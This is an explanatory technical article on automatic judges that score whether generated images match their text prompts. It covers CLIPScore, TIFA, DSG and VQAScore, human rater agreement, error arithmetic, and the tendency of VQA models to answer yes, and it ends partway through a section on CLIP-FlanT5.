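# Automated judges of whether generated images match their prompts, and where they go wrong

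## What an image judge measures and how it is checked against people

A text-to-image model, or generator, makes a picture from a written prompt. An image judge is an automatic system that scores whether the picture matches the prompt. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) give the example "the purple dog is laying across a flower bed". A matching picture has a dog in it, the dog is purple, and it lies among flowers. Judges are checked against people's verdicts, which are slow to collect and cost money. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) needed more than 23,000 human labels to audit eight generators on GenEval, a popular test with 553 short prompts.

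A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts together with a judge. Each generator produces an image for every prompt, the judge scores the images, and the average becomes the generator's benchmark score. If the judge only passes or fails images, the score is the share that pass. A leaderboard ranks the generators by score. According to Kamath and colleagues, papers usually report gains of only two or three points over the previous best model. Developers also train generators to raise a judge's score, so the judge's mistakes can affect the images as well as the rankings. How far a score can be trusted depends on how well the judge agrees with human raters, whether it gives higher scores to images like those in its own training data, and how much of a rise in the score comes from fitting the generator to the judge.

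### Matching the prompt and looking good

How well a picture matches its prompt is separate from how good it looks. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, had people rate both on scales from 1 to 5. In one pilot, raters with a good record gave pictures from Stable Diffusion, an early open generator, an average of 4.18 for matching the text but only 2.65 for looking real. Photographs averaged 4.81 for matching the text and 4.58 for looking real.

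These image judges are meant to measure how well an image matches its prompt, but human raters confuse matching with image quality. Someone who sees a dog with five legs wants to mark the picture down, and if the only question is about the prompt, they will give it a lower score there. Kamath and colleagues therefore asked separately about matching and quality, though they needed only the first answer. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, warn that the human ratings behind many published judges probably include judgements of quality and style. A judge that agrees closely with such ratings may do so partly because it also responds to quality and style.

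*DynEval* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that several well-known judges give similar scores to images that match their prompts equally well but differ greatly in quality. It proposes a judge that scores both matching and quality. The complaint is a fair reason not to choose a generator on a matching score alone, but it doesn't show that the matching score is wrong.

### The kinds of judge

The simplest judges turn the image and the text into two lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are; CLIPScore is the standard example. A detector-based judge, such as GenEval's, finds objects with an object detector and applies fixed rules to the boxes around them. Other judges use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text and outputs text. A part-by-part judge, such as TIFA or DSG, turns the prompt into several questions for the VLM and combines the answers. A whole-prompt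 judge, such as VQAScore, uses a single question about the entire prompt. Learned scorers, such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPS, are trained on human ratings or choices to give an image and its prompt one number. Some benchmarks send the image to a large general-purpose model with grading instructions. In most of these designs, one can replace the underlying pretrained model, called the backbone, without changing the scoring rule.

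### CLIPScore, the old baseline

*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a score for the reverse task, grading machine-written captions for photographs. Image-generation researchers later adopted the score. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web.

CLIP has two encoders that work separately. In the version that Hessel and colleagues used, the image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and reduces it to a vector, a list of 512 numbers. The text encoder reduces the caption to a vector of the same length. During training, pairs that belonged together pulled their two vectors towards the same direction, and mismatched pairs pushed theirs apart. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles, and the score is just a rescaled cosine:

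CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0)

Hessel and colleagues multiply the cosine by 2.5 because the values they observed ranged only from about 0 to 0.4. A cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75.

CLIPScore worked well for captions. It could also usually detect when a caption named the wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions in which one had a single wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", and it gave the true caption the higher score 87% of the time.

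CLIP is much worse at noticing which property belongs to which object. "A black dog and a brown cat" and "a brown dog and a black cat" contain the same words, so a score that only registered the words would treat them alike. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) measured how close CLIP comes to this. Given an image, a correct caption and a version with the attributes swapped, CLIP picked the correct caption in 62% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. When the two sides of a spatial relation were swapped ("the dog is behind the tree", "the tree is behind the dog"), it was right in 56%. The paper attributes this to the training task. A model can usually find the right caption among many unrelated ones just by knowing which things are in the picture, and the tested models lost little accuracy at this even when the words of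 every caption were shuffled. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the fault in the comparison between image and text, and finds that each encoder still contains the information about what belongs to what. CLIPScore consists only of that comparison, so it benefits little from this information.

CLIP also handles long prompts poorly. Its text encoder reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and software normally drops the rest, so an image loses no points for leaving out details that appear only after the cutoff. The useful length seems to be even shorter. In *Long-CLIP* (2024), CLIP hardly got better at finding the image for a long caption once the caption passed 20 tokens. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) finds that CLIP favours early tokens and sentences that summarise the whole.

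CLIPScore also leaves little room to measure improvement among the best generators. Otani and colleagues concluded in 2023 that these generators already equalled photographs on CLIPScore. Ross and colleagues got average cosines between 0.289 and 0.317 for four generators and 0.306 for real photographs on the same everyday captions. The highest-scoring generator itself uses CLIP, which may have raised its score, but that can't be the whole explanation because the three question-based judges in the same study also put it above the photographs.

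CLIPScore agrees poorly with human ratings of single images. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.26, depending on the prompts and how people had labelled the images. Newer judges in the same comparison reached 0.4 to 0.6.

### How people label images, and how far they agree

Raters may say whether an image matches its prompt, grade the match on a scale (usually 1 to 5), or choose the better of two images side by side. Yes/no labels give an easily understood share of correct images, but they treat a picture with one wrong colour the same as a picture of something else entirely. A checklist gives more detail. For their new benchmark, Kamath and colleagues had raters check each atom of the prompt, which is a single checkable part such as an object, a count, an attribute or a relation. An image counts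 as correct only if it gets every atom right.

Rating scales keep more detail than comparisons, but it is somewhat unclear what a 4 means. Comparisons avoid that problem, but Otani and colleagues point out that an image can win because it is good or because the other image is bad, and that the images used for comparison go out of date.

Before comparing a judge with people it makes sense to ask how far people agree with each other. Plain percentages mislead here, because two raters who both say "yes" nearly all the time will agree by accident. The usual measures subtract the accidental part:

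agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected measures of agreement equal 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and Fleiss' kappa is for more. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings, and on a rating scale it can count 2 against 5 as a worse disagreement than 4 against 5. If two raters each accept 90% of the images and agree on 90% of them, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. Raters accept most images from a good generator, so a low kappa on those images doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless.

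The wording of rating labels strongly affects how much raters agree. When Otani and colleagues used the usual vague labels on a five-point scale (roughly "worst" to "best"), alpha for matching was 0.07, close to chance. More specific labels raised it to 0.26, and it reached 0.48 in a later, larger round with better-qualified raters. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately awkward prompts with rare words and misspellings, it fell to 0.19. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023), which used yes/no labels, also found its lowest agreement on DrawBench. When a judge disagrees with human ratings on prompts like these, part of the reason is that the raters disagree with each other.

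The most reliable format is less clear. Otani and colleagues assumed that comparisons are easier for raters and give more consistent answers. Wiles and colleagues, who collected about 100,000 labels in four formats, found the reverse. Marking each word of the prompt gave alphas from 0.66 to 0.82, while side-by-side choices stayed below 0.5 in half of the twelve model comparisons. The second finding rests on far more data and, like the experience with vague labels, suggests that people agree more when the question is narrower.

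Reporting on human evaluation used to be poor. Of the 37 papers that Otani and colleagues surveyed, 17 had no human evaluation, and the other 20 did not report how well their raters agreed. More recent work is better. Kamath and colleagues had three people label each GenEval image, used the majority label, and reported that all three agreed on 85.1% of the images.

### Three ways to grade a judge

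With human labels in hand, one can grade the judge, and the right measure depends on the kind of label.

Spearman correlation suits scales. It replaces both the judge's scores and the human ratings by their ranks and measures how well the two orders match, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Because only the order counts, it doesn't matter that the judge's scores run from 0 to 1 and the ratings from 1 to 5.

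Pairwise accuracy, a suitable measure for side-by-side choices, is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the image people preferred. It depends heavily on how hard the pairs are. A judge that often gives both images the same score also needs a rule for ties (Hessel and colleagues broke them at random).

The usual measure for yes/no labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen image that people accepted higher than a randomly chosen image that they rejected, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a passing score beforehand.

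None of these three measures shows whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that gives 0.9 to every correct image and 0.8 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, yet it would give an average score of 0.85 to a generator that gets half its images right. Some papers therefore report the average distance between the judge's rating and the human one. In *Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark for visual metaphors, this distance is below 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, which the paper counts as close. That seems generous, since a judge that always answered 3 would never be off by more than 2.

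### Good on images, bad on rankings, and the reverse

A judge can be good at ranking generators but bad at judging single images, or the reverse. A leaderboard only requires the ranking to be right, while training a generator or picking the best of several images requires accurate judgments of single images.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of correct images and 40% of wrong ones, so it is right 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Three generators draw 1,000 images each, and people accept 400, 600 and 800 of them. On average the judge passes 240 + 240 = 480 images from the first, 360 + 160 = 520 from the second and 480 + 80 = 560 from the third. It ranks the generators in the same order as people do because it passes correct images more often than wrong ones and its error rates are the same for all three.

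A much better judge can rank two closely matched generators in the wrong order. Suppose the first generator produces 900 correct images out of 1,000 and the second produces 920. The judge's only mistakes are failing 50 of the second generator's correct images, perhaps because its backbone has rarely seen their style. It agrees with people on 97.5% of all images, but it reports 900 correct images for the first generator and 870 for the second.

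A judge can rank systems much as people do and still agree with them only weakly on single images. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tests how well image-editing systems redraw a scene when the camera moves. Its automatic ranking of six systems differs from the human one only in the last two places, which gives a Spearman rank correlation of ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. On single images, however, its two main component scores correlate with human judgments at only about 0.33 and 0.35. A judge can also misrank the systems themselves. When Kamath and colleagues audited GenEval, they found that on the original prompts its judge placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image third of eight generators, while people placed it first.

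A judge that agrees with people on how to rank generators may still be unreliable on single images, and vice versa. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a test of long written text inside images, compares the judge's ranking of nine generators with the human ranking. This supports its leaderboard but would not justify using the judge to grade one image. *Blending Concepts* checked single images instead, with five annotators rating 200 images from just two generators. Its ranking of models therefore rests mainly on two VLM judges producing similar orders, which would also happen if both had the same blind spots.

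### What a judge's errors do to the score

For a judge that passes or fails images, a little arithmetic shows how its errors reach the benchmark score. Let p be the share of a generator's images that people call correct. The judge passes a share T of the correct images and a share F of the wrong ones. An image that the judge passes and people reject is a false pass, so F is the rate of false passes; the reverse is a false fail, with rate 1 − T. Passed images come from two groups. Correct images make up p of the total and contribute pT, wrong ones make up 1 − p and contribute (1 − p)F. Hence

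reported score = pT + (1 − p)F.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for judges of text. The formula also holds for judges that score each image from 0 to 1, if T and F are the average scores of correct and wrong images.

Take a judge that is right about 85% of the images of either kind, so T = 0.85 and F = 0.15:

| Correct according to people | Reported score | Difference in points |
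|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | +12 |
| 45% | 46.5% | +1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 64% | −6 |
| 90% | 78% | −12 |
| 95% | 81.5% | −13.5 |
| 100% | 85% | −15 |

When 45% of a generator's images are correct, the judge's score is nearly right, but only because its errors almost cancel: false fails remove 6.75 points and false passes add 8.25. When 95% are correct, there are few wrong images to pass by mistake, so false fails remove 14.25 points and false passes add only 0.75. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but its score is far too low for the better generator. Even a flawless generator could not score above 85%.

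By the same formula, the measured gap between two generators is the true gap multiplied by T − F, here 0.7, so a 10-point improvement is measured as 7 points. If T is larger than F and both are the same for every generator, the judge ranks the generators correctly, apart from sampling error. The ranking can be wrong when T or F differs between generators, as in the example with the 50 failed images.

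If T and F are known, one can turn the formula around:

p = (reported score − F) / (T − F).

For the 95% row, this gives (0.815 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.95, the true rate. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, with T and F estimated from a set of examples that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes its limits. When T and F are close together, the division magnifies small errors. For the near-coin judge above, with T − F = 0.2, an error of two points in the reported score becomes ten in the corrected one. Reusing one set of labels for several models also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

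That assumption can fail badly for image judges. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured a VLM judge's error rates on two sets of images generated from the same prompts. People accepted 70.4% of the first set, and the judge had T = 0.95 and F = 0.347. The judge accepted 77.1%, as the formula predicts. The second set came from a version of the generator with extra training. People accepted 75.9% of it, the judge accepted 76.6%, and F was only 0.188. The judge's second score was therefore nearly right, but correcting it with the first set's error rates would lower it to 69.5%.

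## TIFA and DSG: splitting the prompt into questions

A CLIPScore of 0.75 doesn't show whether the dog is missing or merely the wrong colour. In *TIFA* (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with question Answering, 2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues proposed a part-by-part judge that makes this distinction. A VLM, here called a visual question answering (VQA) model, answers questions about the image, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt.

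### How TIFA works

GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, writes the questions by following 15 hand-made examples. It lists the elements of the prompt, puts each into one of 12 categories, such as object, activity, colour or counting, and writes two questions per element. The first is a yes/no question whose answer should be "yes" if the image matches the prompt, and the second is a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is the element. For "a photo of three dogs", the element "three" leads to "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are in the photo?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.

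Next, a text-only model called UnifiedQA answers the same questions from the prompt. TIFA keeps a question only if UnifiedQA picks the same choice as GPT-3 and gives nearly the same answer when it isn't given the choices. Hu and colleagues had people check 1,000 of the questions TIFA kept, and only 7 were unreasonable.

The VQA model then answers the surviving questions from the image. For N questions,

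TIFA = (1/N) × Σ [VQA answer to question i = expected answer to question i],

where each bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

The ready-made benchmark, TIFA v1.0, has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, or about six questions per prompt. About half the prompts are captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs described by crowd workers. The rest come from earlier tests of image generators.

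To compare TIFA with human ratings, Hu and colleagues had people rate 800 images from 1 to 5. Five generators had made the images from 160 prompts. With mPLUG as its VQA model, TIFA had a Spearman correlation of 0.597 with the ratings, compared with 0.332 for CLIPScore. The comparison favoured TIFA somewhat, because raters were told to count the missing or wrong elements and base their rating on that count.

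### What DSG changes

TIFA gives every question the same weight, so an element with two questions counts twice as much as an element with one. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the prompt is "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", and according to the VQA model the dog in the image is dry and not standing. UnifiedQA had removed one of the two questions about standing but kept both questions about wetness. The image therefore lost two points out of ten for the dry coat and only one for the posture, for a score of 0.7.

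Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, set out to fix such problems. Their judge, DSG, takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired the idea of breaking a sentence into its simplest propositions. DSG should have exactly one question for each atom of the prompt. A language model works in three steps:

1. It lists the atoms as short tuples, such as (dog) for an object or (dog, red) for an attribute.
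2. It rewrites each tuple as a yes/no question, and the expected answer is always "yes".
3. It records which atoms depend on which others. "The dog is red" depends on "there is a dog", so the question about the dog is the parent of the question about its colour.

If the VQA model answers "no" to a parent question, DSG counts all of its child questions as "no", whatever the model answered. VQA models can contradict themselves by answering "no" to a parent question and "yes" to its child. For one image, Cho and colleagues' model answered that there was no car, and also that the car was playing soccer. The score is the share of questions that still count as "yes" after this correction.

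*TIFA* lists the questions for "A red colored dog", which makes a convenient test. Suppose one generator draws a red cat and another a black dog, and the VQA model makes the same kind of mistake as with the car:

| Question | Expected | Red cat | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA: Is this a dog? | yes | no | yes |
| TIFA: What animal is in the picture? | dog | cat | dog |
| TIFA: Is the dog red? | yes | yes | no |
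| TIFA: What color is the dog? | red | red | black |
| **TIFA score** | | **2/4 = 0.5** | **2/4 = 0.5** |
| DSG: Is there a dog? | yes | no | yes |
| DSG: Is the dog red? | yes | yes, counted as no | no |
| **DSG score** | | **0/2 = 0** | **1/2 = 0.5** |

TIFA gives both images the same score. DSG gives the cat no credit for being red, which matches Hu and colleagues' instruction to their raters that if an object is missing, its attributes are missing too.

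### Agreement with people

DSG's questions are more focused than TIFA's and repeat each other less. On 30 prompts, experts judged that 96.5% of DSG's questions asked about only one thing and 97.5% were not duplicates, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% for TIFA.

DSG's better questions didn't always bring its scores closer to human ratings than TIFA's. Cho and colleagues collected new ratings for TIFA's 160 prompts and the same five generators. With Google's VQA model PaLI, DSG's scores had a correlation of 0.571 with these ratings, compared with 0.431 for TIFA's. With another VQA model, InstructBLIP, TIFA was slightly ahead, at 0.460 to DSG's 0.442.

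The original form of TIFA, which used mPLUG, also correlated much less with the new ratings, at 0.352 instead of 0.597. CLIPScore's correlation fell from 0.332 to 0.276. TIFA's lead over CLIPScore shrank from 0.27 to 0.08, so most of the lead that Hu and colleagues reported seems to have depended on the particular raters.

The dependency rule hardly affects how closely DSG's scores follow the ratings (0.571 with it and 0.570 without). It matters more for individual questions, where it raised PaLI's agreement with people from 65.2% to 73.8%. The rule is therefore useful for finding out what is wrong with an image, but makes little difference to a leaderboard.

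Cho and colleagues also had people and PaLI answer the same questions about images for a larger set, DSG-1k, with 1,060 prompts from ten sources. The generators were Stable Diffusion 2.1 and versions of Google's Imagen and Muse. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers after the dependency rule:

| Prompts | Answers from | Stable Diffusion | Imagen | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | PaLI | 80.5 | 83.9 | 83.4 |
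| All | People | 59.1 | 66.2 | 63.1 |
| Counting | PaLI | 70.4 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| Counting | People | 48.0 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| Defying common sense | PaLI | 84.4 | 82.8 | 84.9 |
| Defying common sense | People | 69.6 | 79.6 | 73.4 |

PaLI's overall ranking is right, but its scores are about 20 points too high, and they shrink Imagen's lead over Stable Diffusion from 7.1 points to 3.4. Within individual categories, the ranking can be wrong. On prompts that defy common sense, such as a man riding a jet ski through the desert, people rated Imagen highest by a wide margin, while PaLI rated it lowest. On counting prompts, PaLI reversed the human order, although the differences are small.

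### The tendency to answer yes

PaLI's scores were furthest from people's on questions about written text. For Stable Diffusion's images, it answered "yes" to 70.6% of those questions, while people answered "yes" to 5.1%. According to Cho and colleagues, the model almost always answered "yes" if the image had any text in it.

Researchers had known for years that VQA models answer "yes" too often and tend to pick the first option in a list. Ross and colleagues showed that this is a serious problem for judges such as TIFA and DSG, because those are usually the expected answers. When they generated questions for COCO captions, "yes" was the expected answer to 99.7% of TIFA's yes/no questions and to all of DSG's. In TIFA's multiple-choice questions, the first option was correct 94% of the time. A program that always answered "yes" or chose the first option, without using the image, would get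 about 97% of TIFA's questions right and 100% of DSG's.

This makes the usual chance baselines misleading. Ross and colleagues report that random guessing on COCO prompts scores 43.1 with TIFA and 33.4 with DSG. DSG's figure is below 50 because a child question counts only if its parent also gets a "yes", so random guessing earns that point only a quarter of the time. A DSG score of 80 looks high compared with 33.4, but answering "yes" to every question would score 100.

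The skewed questions are a flaw in the judges and have nothing to do with how hard the prompts are, but they don't show how large the bias is in practice. Ross and colleagues didn't measure how often their VQA model answered "yes" when the truth was "no", and it clearly answered "no" fairly often, since their weakest generator scored only 55.4 with DSG. Cho and colleagues' comparison with people is better evidence of the bias's size, but it covers PaLI, an older model.

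Newer models can also be too strict. In *KnowVis* (2026), a test of whether generators get facts about the world right, the automatic judge tended to penalise handwritten or rendered text. In one case it treated the decorative lettering on a nautical chart as an annotation and marked the image down because the letters spelled nothing, though people did not object to the lettering. A correction for yes-bias developed on PaLI could therefore make a current judge worse.

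### Do these judges use the image?

In December 2024, Ross and colleagues examined the construct validity of CLIPScore, TIFA, DSG and a fourth judge, VPEval, meaning whether each score measures what it is supposed to measure. *Visual Programming for Text-to-Image Generation and Evaluation* (2023) introduced VPEval, in which a language model writes a small program for each prompt. The program calls an object detector, a text reader or a VQA model, depending on what needs checking, and returns boxes and written explanations with its verdict. Specialised tools like these have had mixed results. When Cho and colleagues added a text reader to PaLI, agreement with people on prompts about text rose from 60.3% to 66.8%, but adding a detector for counting lowered it slightly.

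Ross and colleagues used captions from COCO and from Winoground, which pairs captions that have the same words in a different order ("truck fire" and "fire truck"). They scored images from four generators as well as the original photographs. They used one newer language model to write all the questions and one VQA model to answer most of them, so their TIFA and DSG differ slightly from the originals.

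#### Photographs that lose to generated images

The generator with the highest CLIPScore also beat the photographs on COCO captions, by 85.3 to 83.0 with TIFA and 81.5 to 79.2 with DSG. Its lead was larger on Winoground, at 71.0 to 66.8 with TIFA and 68.4 to 63.7 with DSG. These results may not be errors, because a generator can put exactly what the caption mentions in the middle of the picture, while a photograph has many other things in it, and crowd workers sometimes describe photographs wrongly. The results mostly show that a photograph is a poor example of a perfect match to a caption. Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking with weaker generators, where all five VQA models they tried gave photographs the highest TIFA scores.

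#### Longer prompts and lower scores

DSG scores fell as COCO captions got longer, with Spearman correlations between −0.74 and −0.94 for the five image sources. TIFA's correlations were weaker, from −0.45 to −0.74.

The correlations with caption length are probably less dramatic than they look. Ross and colleagues don't mark a correlation of 0.29 between CLIPScore and caption length as statistically significant, but they do mark one of 0.04 between CLIPScore and another property. With more than 11,000 images per source, 0.29 would be highly significant. It would be insignificant only with fewer than about 50 data points, so the length correlations seem to use the average score for each caption length. Averaging removes the scatter between images, so if the average score fell from 0.80 to 0.78 in even steps as captions got longer, the correlation would be a perfect −1.

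Harder prompts could explain much of the decline. Hu and colleagues also saw scores drop quickly for every generator once a prompt named more than five objects, animals, people or foods. Ross and colleagues suggest that more questions give the model more chances to make a mistake, but this can't fully explain the decline, because the score is the share of questions that pass. If every question failed 10% of the time, the average score would be 0.9 whether a prompt had three questions or ten. Long prompts score lower only if their individual atoms are harder to draw or check.

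DSG scores for the photographs also fell with caption length (−0.74), and this can't be explained by a generator because none was involved. The VQA model may miss small details mentioned in longer captions, which would be an error in the judge, or the longer captions may contain more mistakes by the crowd workers. DSG's dependency rule may add to the decline, since one wrong "no" to a parent question also removes the credit for its children. However, Hu and colleagues found that TIFA scores for photographs stayed about level as the number of things named in the caption rose from one to nine, so it is unclear whether long captions lower the scores of correct images.

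#### No relation to visual properties

Ross and colleagues also compared the scores with three visual properties, all taken from the words of the prompt: concreteness, imageability (how easily a word brings an image to mind), and the share of words that name an object class in ImageNet, a large image collection. They found almost no relation. On COCO, no judge's correlation with concreteness or imageability went beyond 0.12. They conclude that the judges may not make enough use of visual information. But a judge could inspect every image perfectly and still show no relation to these properties of the prompt, so the result is very little evidence of whether the judges use the image.

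#### Counting the questions

The number of questions correlated even more strongly with the scores on COCO (−0.92 to −0.97). In each row, the table lists the same figure for TIFA, VPEval and DSG, which suggests a copying error or very few data points. On Winoground, the correlation was much weaker for TIFA (−0.08 to −0.44).

Every generator gets the same questions for a given prompt, so the number of questions can't help to rank generators or to tell a correct image from a wrong one. Ross and colleagues are therefore not justified in suggesting that the language model alone might supply enough information to drop the VQA model.

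#### Removing parts of the judge

Ross and colleagues then changed one part of the judges at a time and watched the average scores:

- With a random image in place of the right one, scores fell steeply for every judge.
- With the words of each question in random order, scores also fell. CLIPScore, for which they shuffled the caption, changed the least.
- With CLIP choosing the answers in place of the VQA model, scores fell about as much as with shuffled words.
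- With a language model that never saw the image, scores came close to those with the VQA model.

The last result is the most damaging, because it means that one can guess most of the expected answers from the questions alone, so an image can get a high score without anyone checking it. The VQA model did use the images, since random images scored lower. But random images are an easy test. If the prompt is about a dog and the picture shows a kitchen, even a model that leans heavily towards "yes" can answer "no". A nearly correct image with one wrong attribute is harder to judge, and none of these experiments isolates that case.

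They also don't include human judgments. We can't tell whether a change made the judge better or worse just from whether the average score rose or fell. The program that always answers "yes" gets a high average without checking the images.

### Missing questions and attempts at repair

Every later step depends on the questions. TIFA's filter only removes questions, so it can't add one for an atom that GPT-3 missed. Cho and colleagues found that 98.3% of DSG's questions matched an atom in a human-written list, and that the questions covered 96.0% of the list. But that check used only TIFA's 160 prompts, which are mostly short, and GPT-3.5 did the matching. Real users also ask for pictures that are "highly detailed" or "8k", and these qualities are hard to score because people disagree about whether an image has them.

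*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) repeated DSG's first step with a current model, Qwen3.5-27B, and found worse problems. For 13% of Winoground's caption pairs, the two captions led to identical questions, so DSG gives both the same score for any image, however good the VQA model is. On a set of simple captions written to test negation, the model listed no atoms for 30.5% of the captions, including 22.7% of those without negation. DSG also treats "yes" as the correct answer to every question, so it can't handle a caption like "a kitchen with no people".

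DEPICT's repair is to write the questions directly from the whole prompt and to ask each one twice, once about the image and once about the prompt alone. Let v be the probability of "yes" from the image and t the probability of "yes" from the prompt. Leaving aside the small probability of other answers,

agreement = v × t + (1 − v) × (1 − t), with weight |2t − 1|.

If the prompt asks for a red dog, t for "is the dog red?" might be 0.95. An image of a black dog might give v = 0.2. The agreement is 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23, with a weight of 0.9. A question that the prompt leaves open has t near 0.5 and so has little weight. The final score is the average of this part-by-part score and the score on a single question about the whole prompt.

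Ramos and colleagues compared the designs on GenAI-Bench, which has human ratings for 9,600 images, using the same backbone throughout. DSG's correlation with the ratings was 0.549. Neither change helped much alone: the agreement rule with DSG-style questions gave 0.573, and the new questions with a plain yes/no rule gave 0.513. Together they reached 0.671, and adding the question about the whole prompt raised the correlation to 0.720. Ramos and colleagues point out that the same model still answers from both the image and the prompt, so if the same false assumption affects both answers, the error looks like agreement.

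Better backbones alone have helped DSG less than one might expect. With Qwen3.5-27B, DSG reached a correlation of 0.673 on TIFA's 160 prompts, compared with the 0.597 that Hu and colleagues reported for TIFA in 2023. On GenAI-Bench, DSG scored no higher than 0.551 with any of the eleven backbones. Soft-TIFA, a newer variant that uses the probability of "yes" instead of a plain yes or no, did better than DSG with some backbones and worse with others.

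Plain yes/no answers also make DSG scores unstable. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) added 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255, an invisible change. The DSG score of an image moved by 3.09 points on average and by as much as 50. With five questions per prompt, a single changed answer moves the score by 20 points, and more if other questions depend on it. Most of this should cancel out over a thousand prompts, but not in a choice between two images. Zhang and Wan also found that two generators swapped second and third place after regenerating their images with a different random seed. The two were less than a point apart, so the swap may have come from chance differences in the images as much as from a fault in the judge.

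Researchers still use both judges. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) lists TIFA and DSG among its benchmarks, although *FineGRAIN* (2025) argues that their questions mostly test things that generators can already do. *VisualPrompter* (2025), a system that rewrites prompts to get better images, uses DSG both to find the flaws and to score the results, so its gains may partly come from fitting the judge. It cites the 98.3% and 96.0% from Cho and colleagues as evidence that DSG has "near-perfect reliability", but those figures only measure how well the questions match the prompt. Cho and colleagues also checked the answers, and found that PaLI agreed with people on 73.8% of the questions.

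## VQAScore: asking one question about the whole prompt

One way to avoid missing or senseless questions is to write none. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed a whole-prompt judge called VQAScore. It puts the unchanged prompt into one fixed question:

Does this figure show "{prompt}"? Please answer yes or no.

The score is the probability that the VQA model answers "Yes":

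VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

### Reading the probability

A VQA model writes its answer one token at a time. Before choosing a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number z, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

P("Yes") = exp(z of "Yes") / Σ exp(z of each token)

Suppose the prompt is "three white and two brown eggs". One image shows exactly that, and another shows two white eggs and three brown ones. For the first image, the model might give "Yes" a logit of 2.0 and "No" a logit of 1.2, with negligible probability for everything else. The score is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 3.32) = 0.69. For the second, it might give "Yes" 1.4 and "No" 1.2, for a score of 4.06 / (4.06 + 3.32) = 0.55. The model would answer "yes" both times, but the probabilities rank the images correctly. So a model that says "yes" too often can still be a useful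 judge if it is more confident about the correct images.

Lin and colleagues measured how much this matters on Winoground's reordered captions. Each of its 400 examples has two captions and two images. The strictest measure, the group score, is the share of examples in which both correct pairs score higher than both wrong pairs. With CLIP-FlanT5 as the VQA model throughout, the group scores were:

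| Questions | Plain answers | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| DSG's questions | 9.8% | 28.3% |
| One question about the whole prompt | 15.3% | 46.0% |

Ties explain part of the difference between the columns. With plain answers, an example counts only if the model answers "yes" for both correct pairs and "no" for both wrong ones. Random answers would do this once in 16 tries, whereas random scores without ties would succeed once in 6. But 46.0% is far above one in six, so the probabilities contain information that the plain answers lose.

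The rows differ because DSG's questions often miss what distinguishes two captions. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", the questions included "is there another person?", which has the same answer if the two moods are swapped. In this test, about half of VQAScore's lead over DSG came from using probabilities and the rest from asking about the whole prompt in one question.

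One could also ask a large model to score the match from 0 to 100, but *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024) argues that such models give most images similar scores, such as 90, whether or not they match their prompts.

Probabilities help only if they vary between images. When Ramos and colleagues let the VLM Qwen3.5-27B reason before answering, its probabilities moved towards 0 and 1. VQAScore's correlation with human ratings on 600 images fell from 0.712 to 0.664 because many images had tied scores. But reasoning raised the group score from 75.5% to 78.2% on Winoground, where the judge only has to separate two captions.

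### CLIP-FlanT5, the original backbone

In many VQA models of the time, such as LLaVA-1.5, the image comes before the question and each token can depend only on earlier ones, so the question can't affect how the model processes the image. Lin and colleagues built CLIP-FlanT5 to avoid this. It connects CLIP's image encoder to FlanT5, a language model whose encoder lets the image and the question influence each other.

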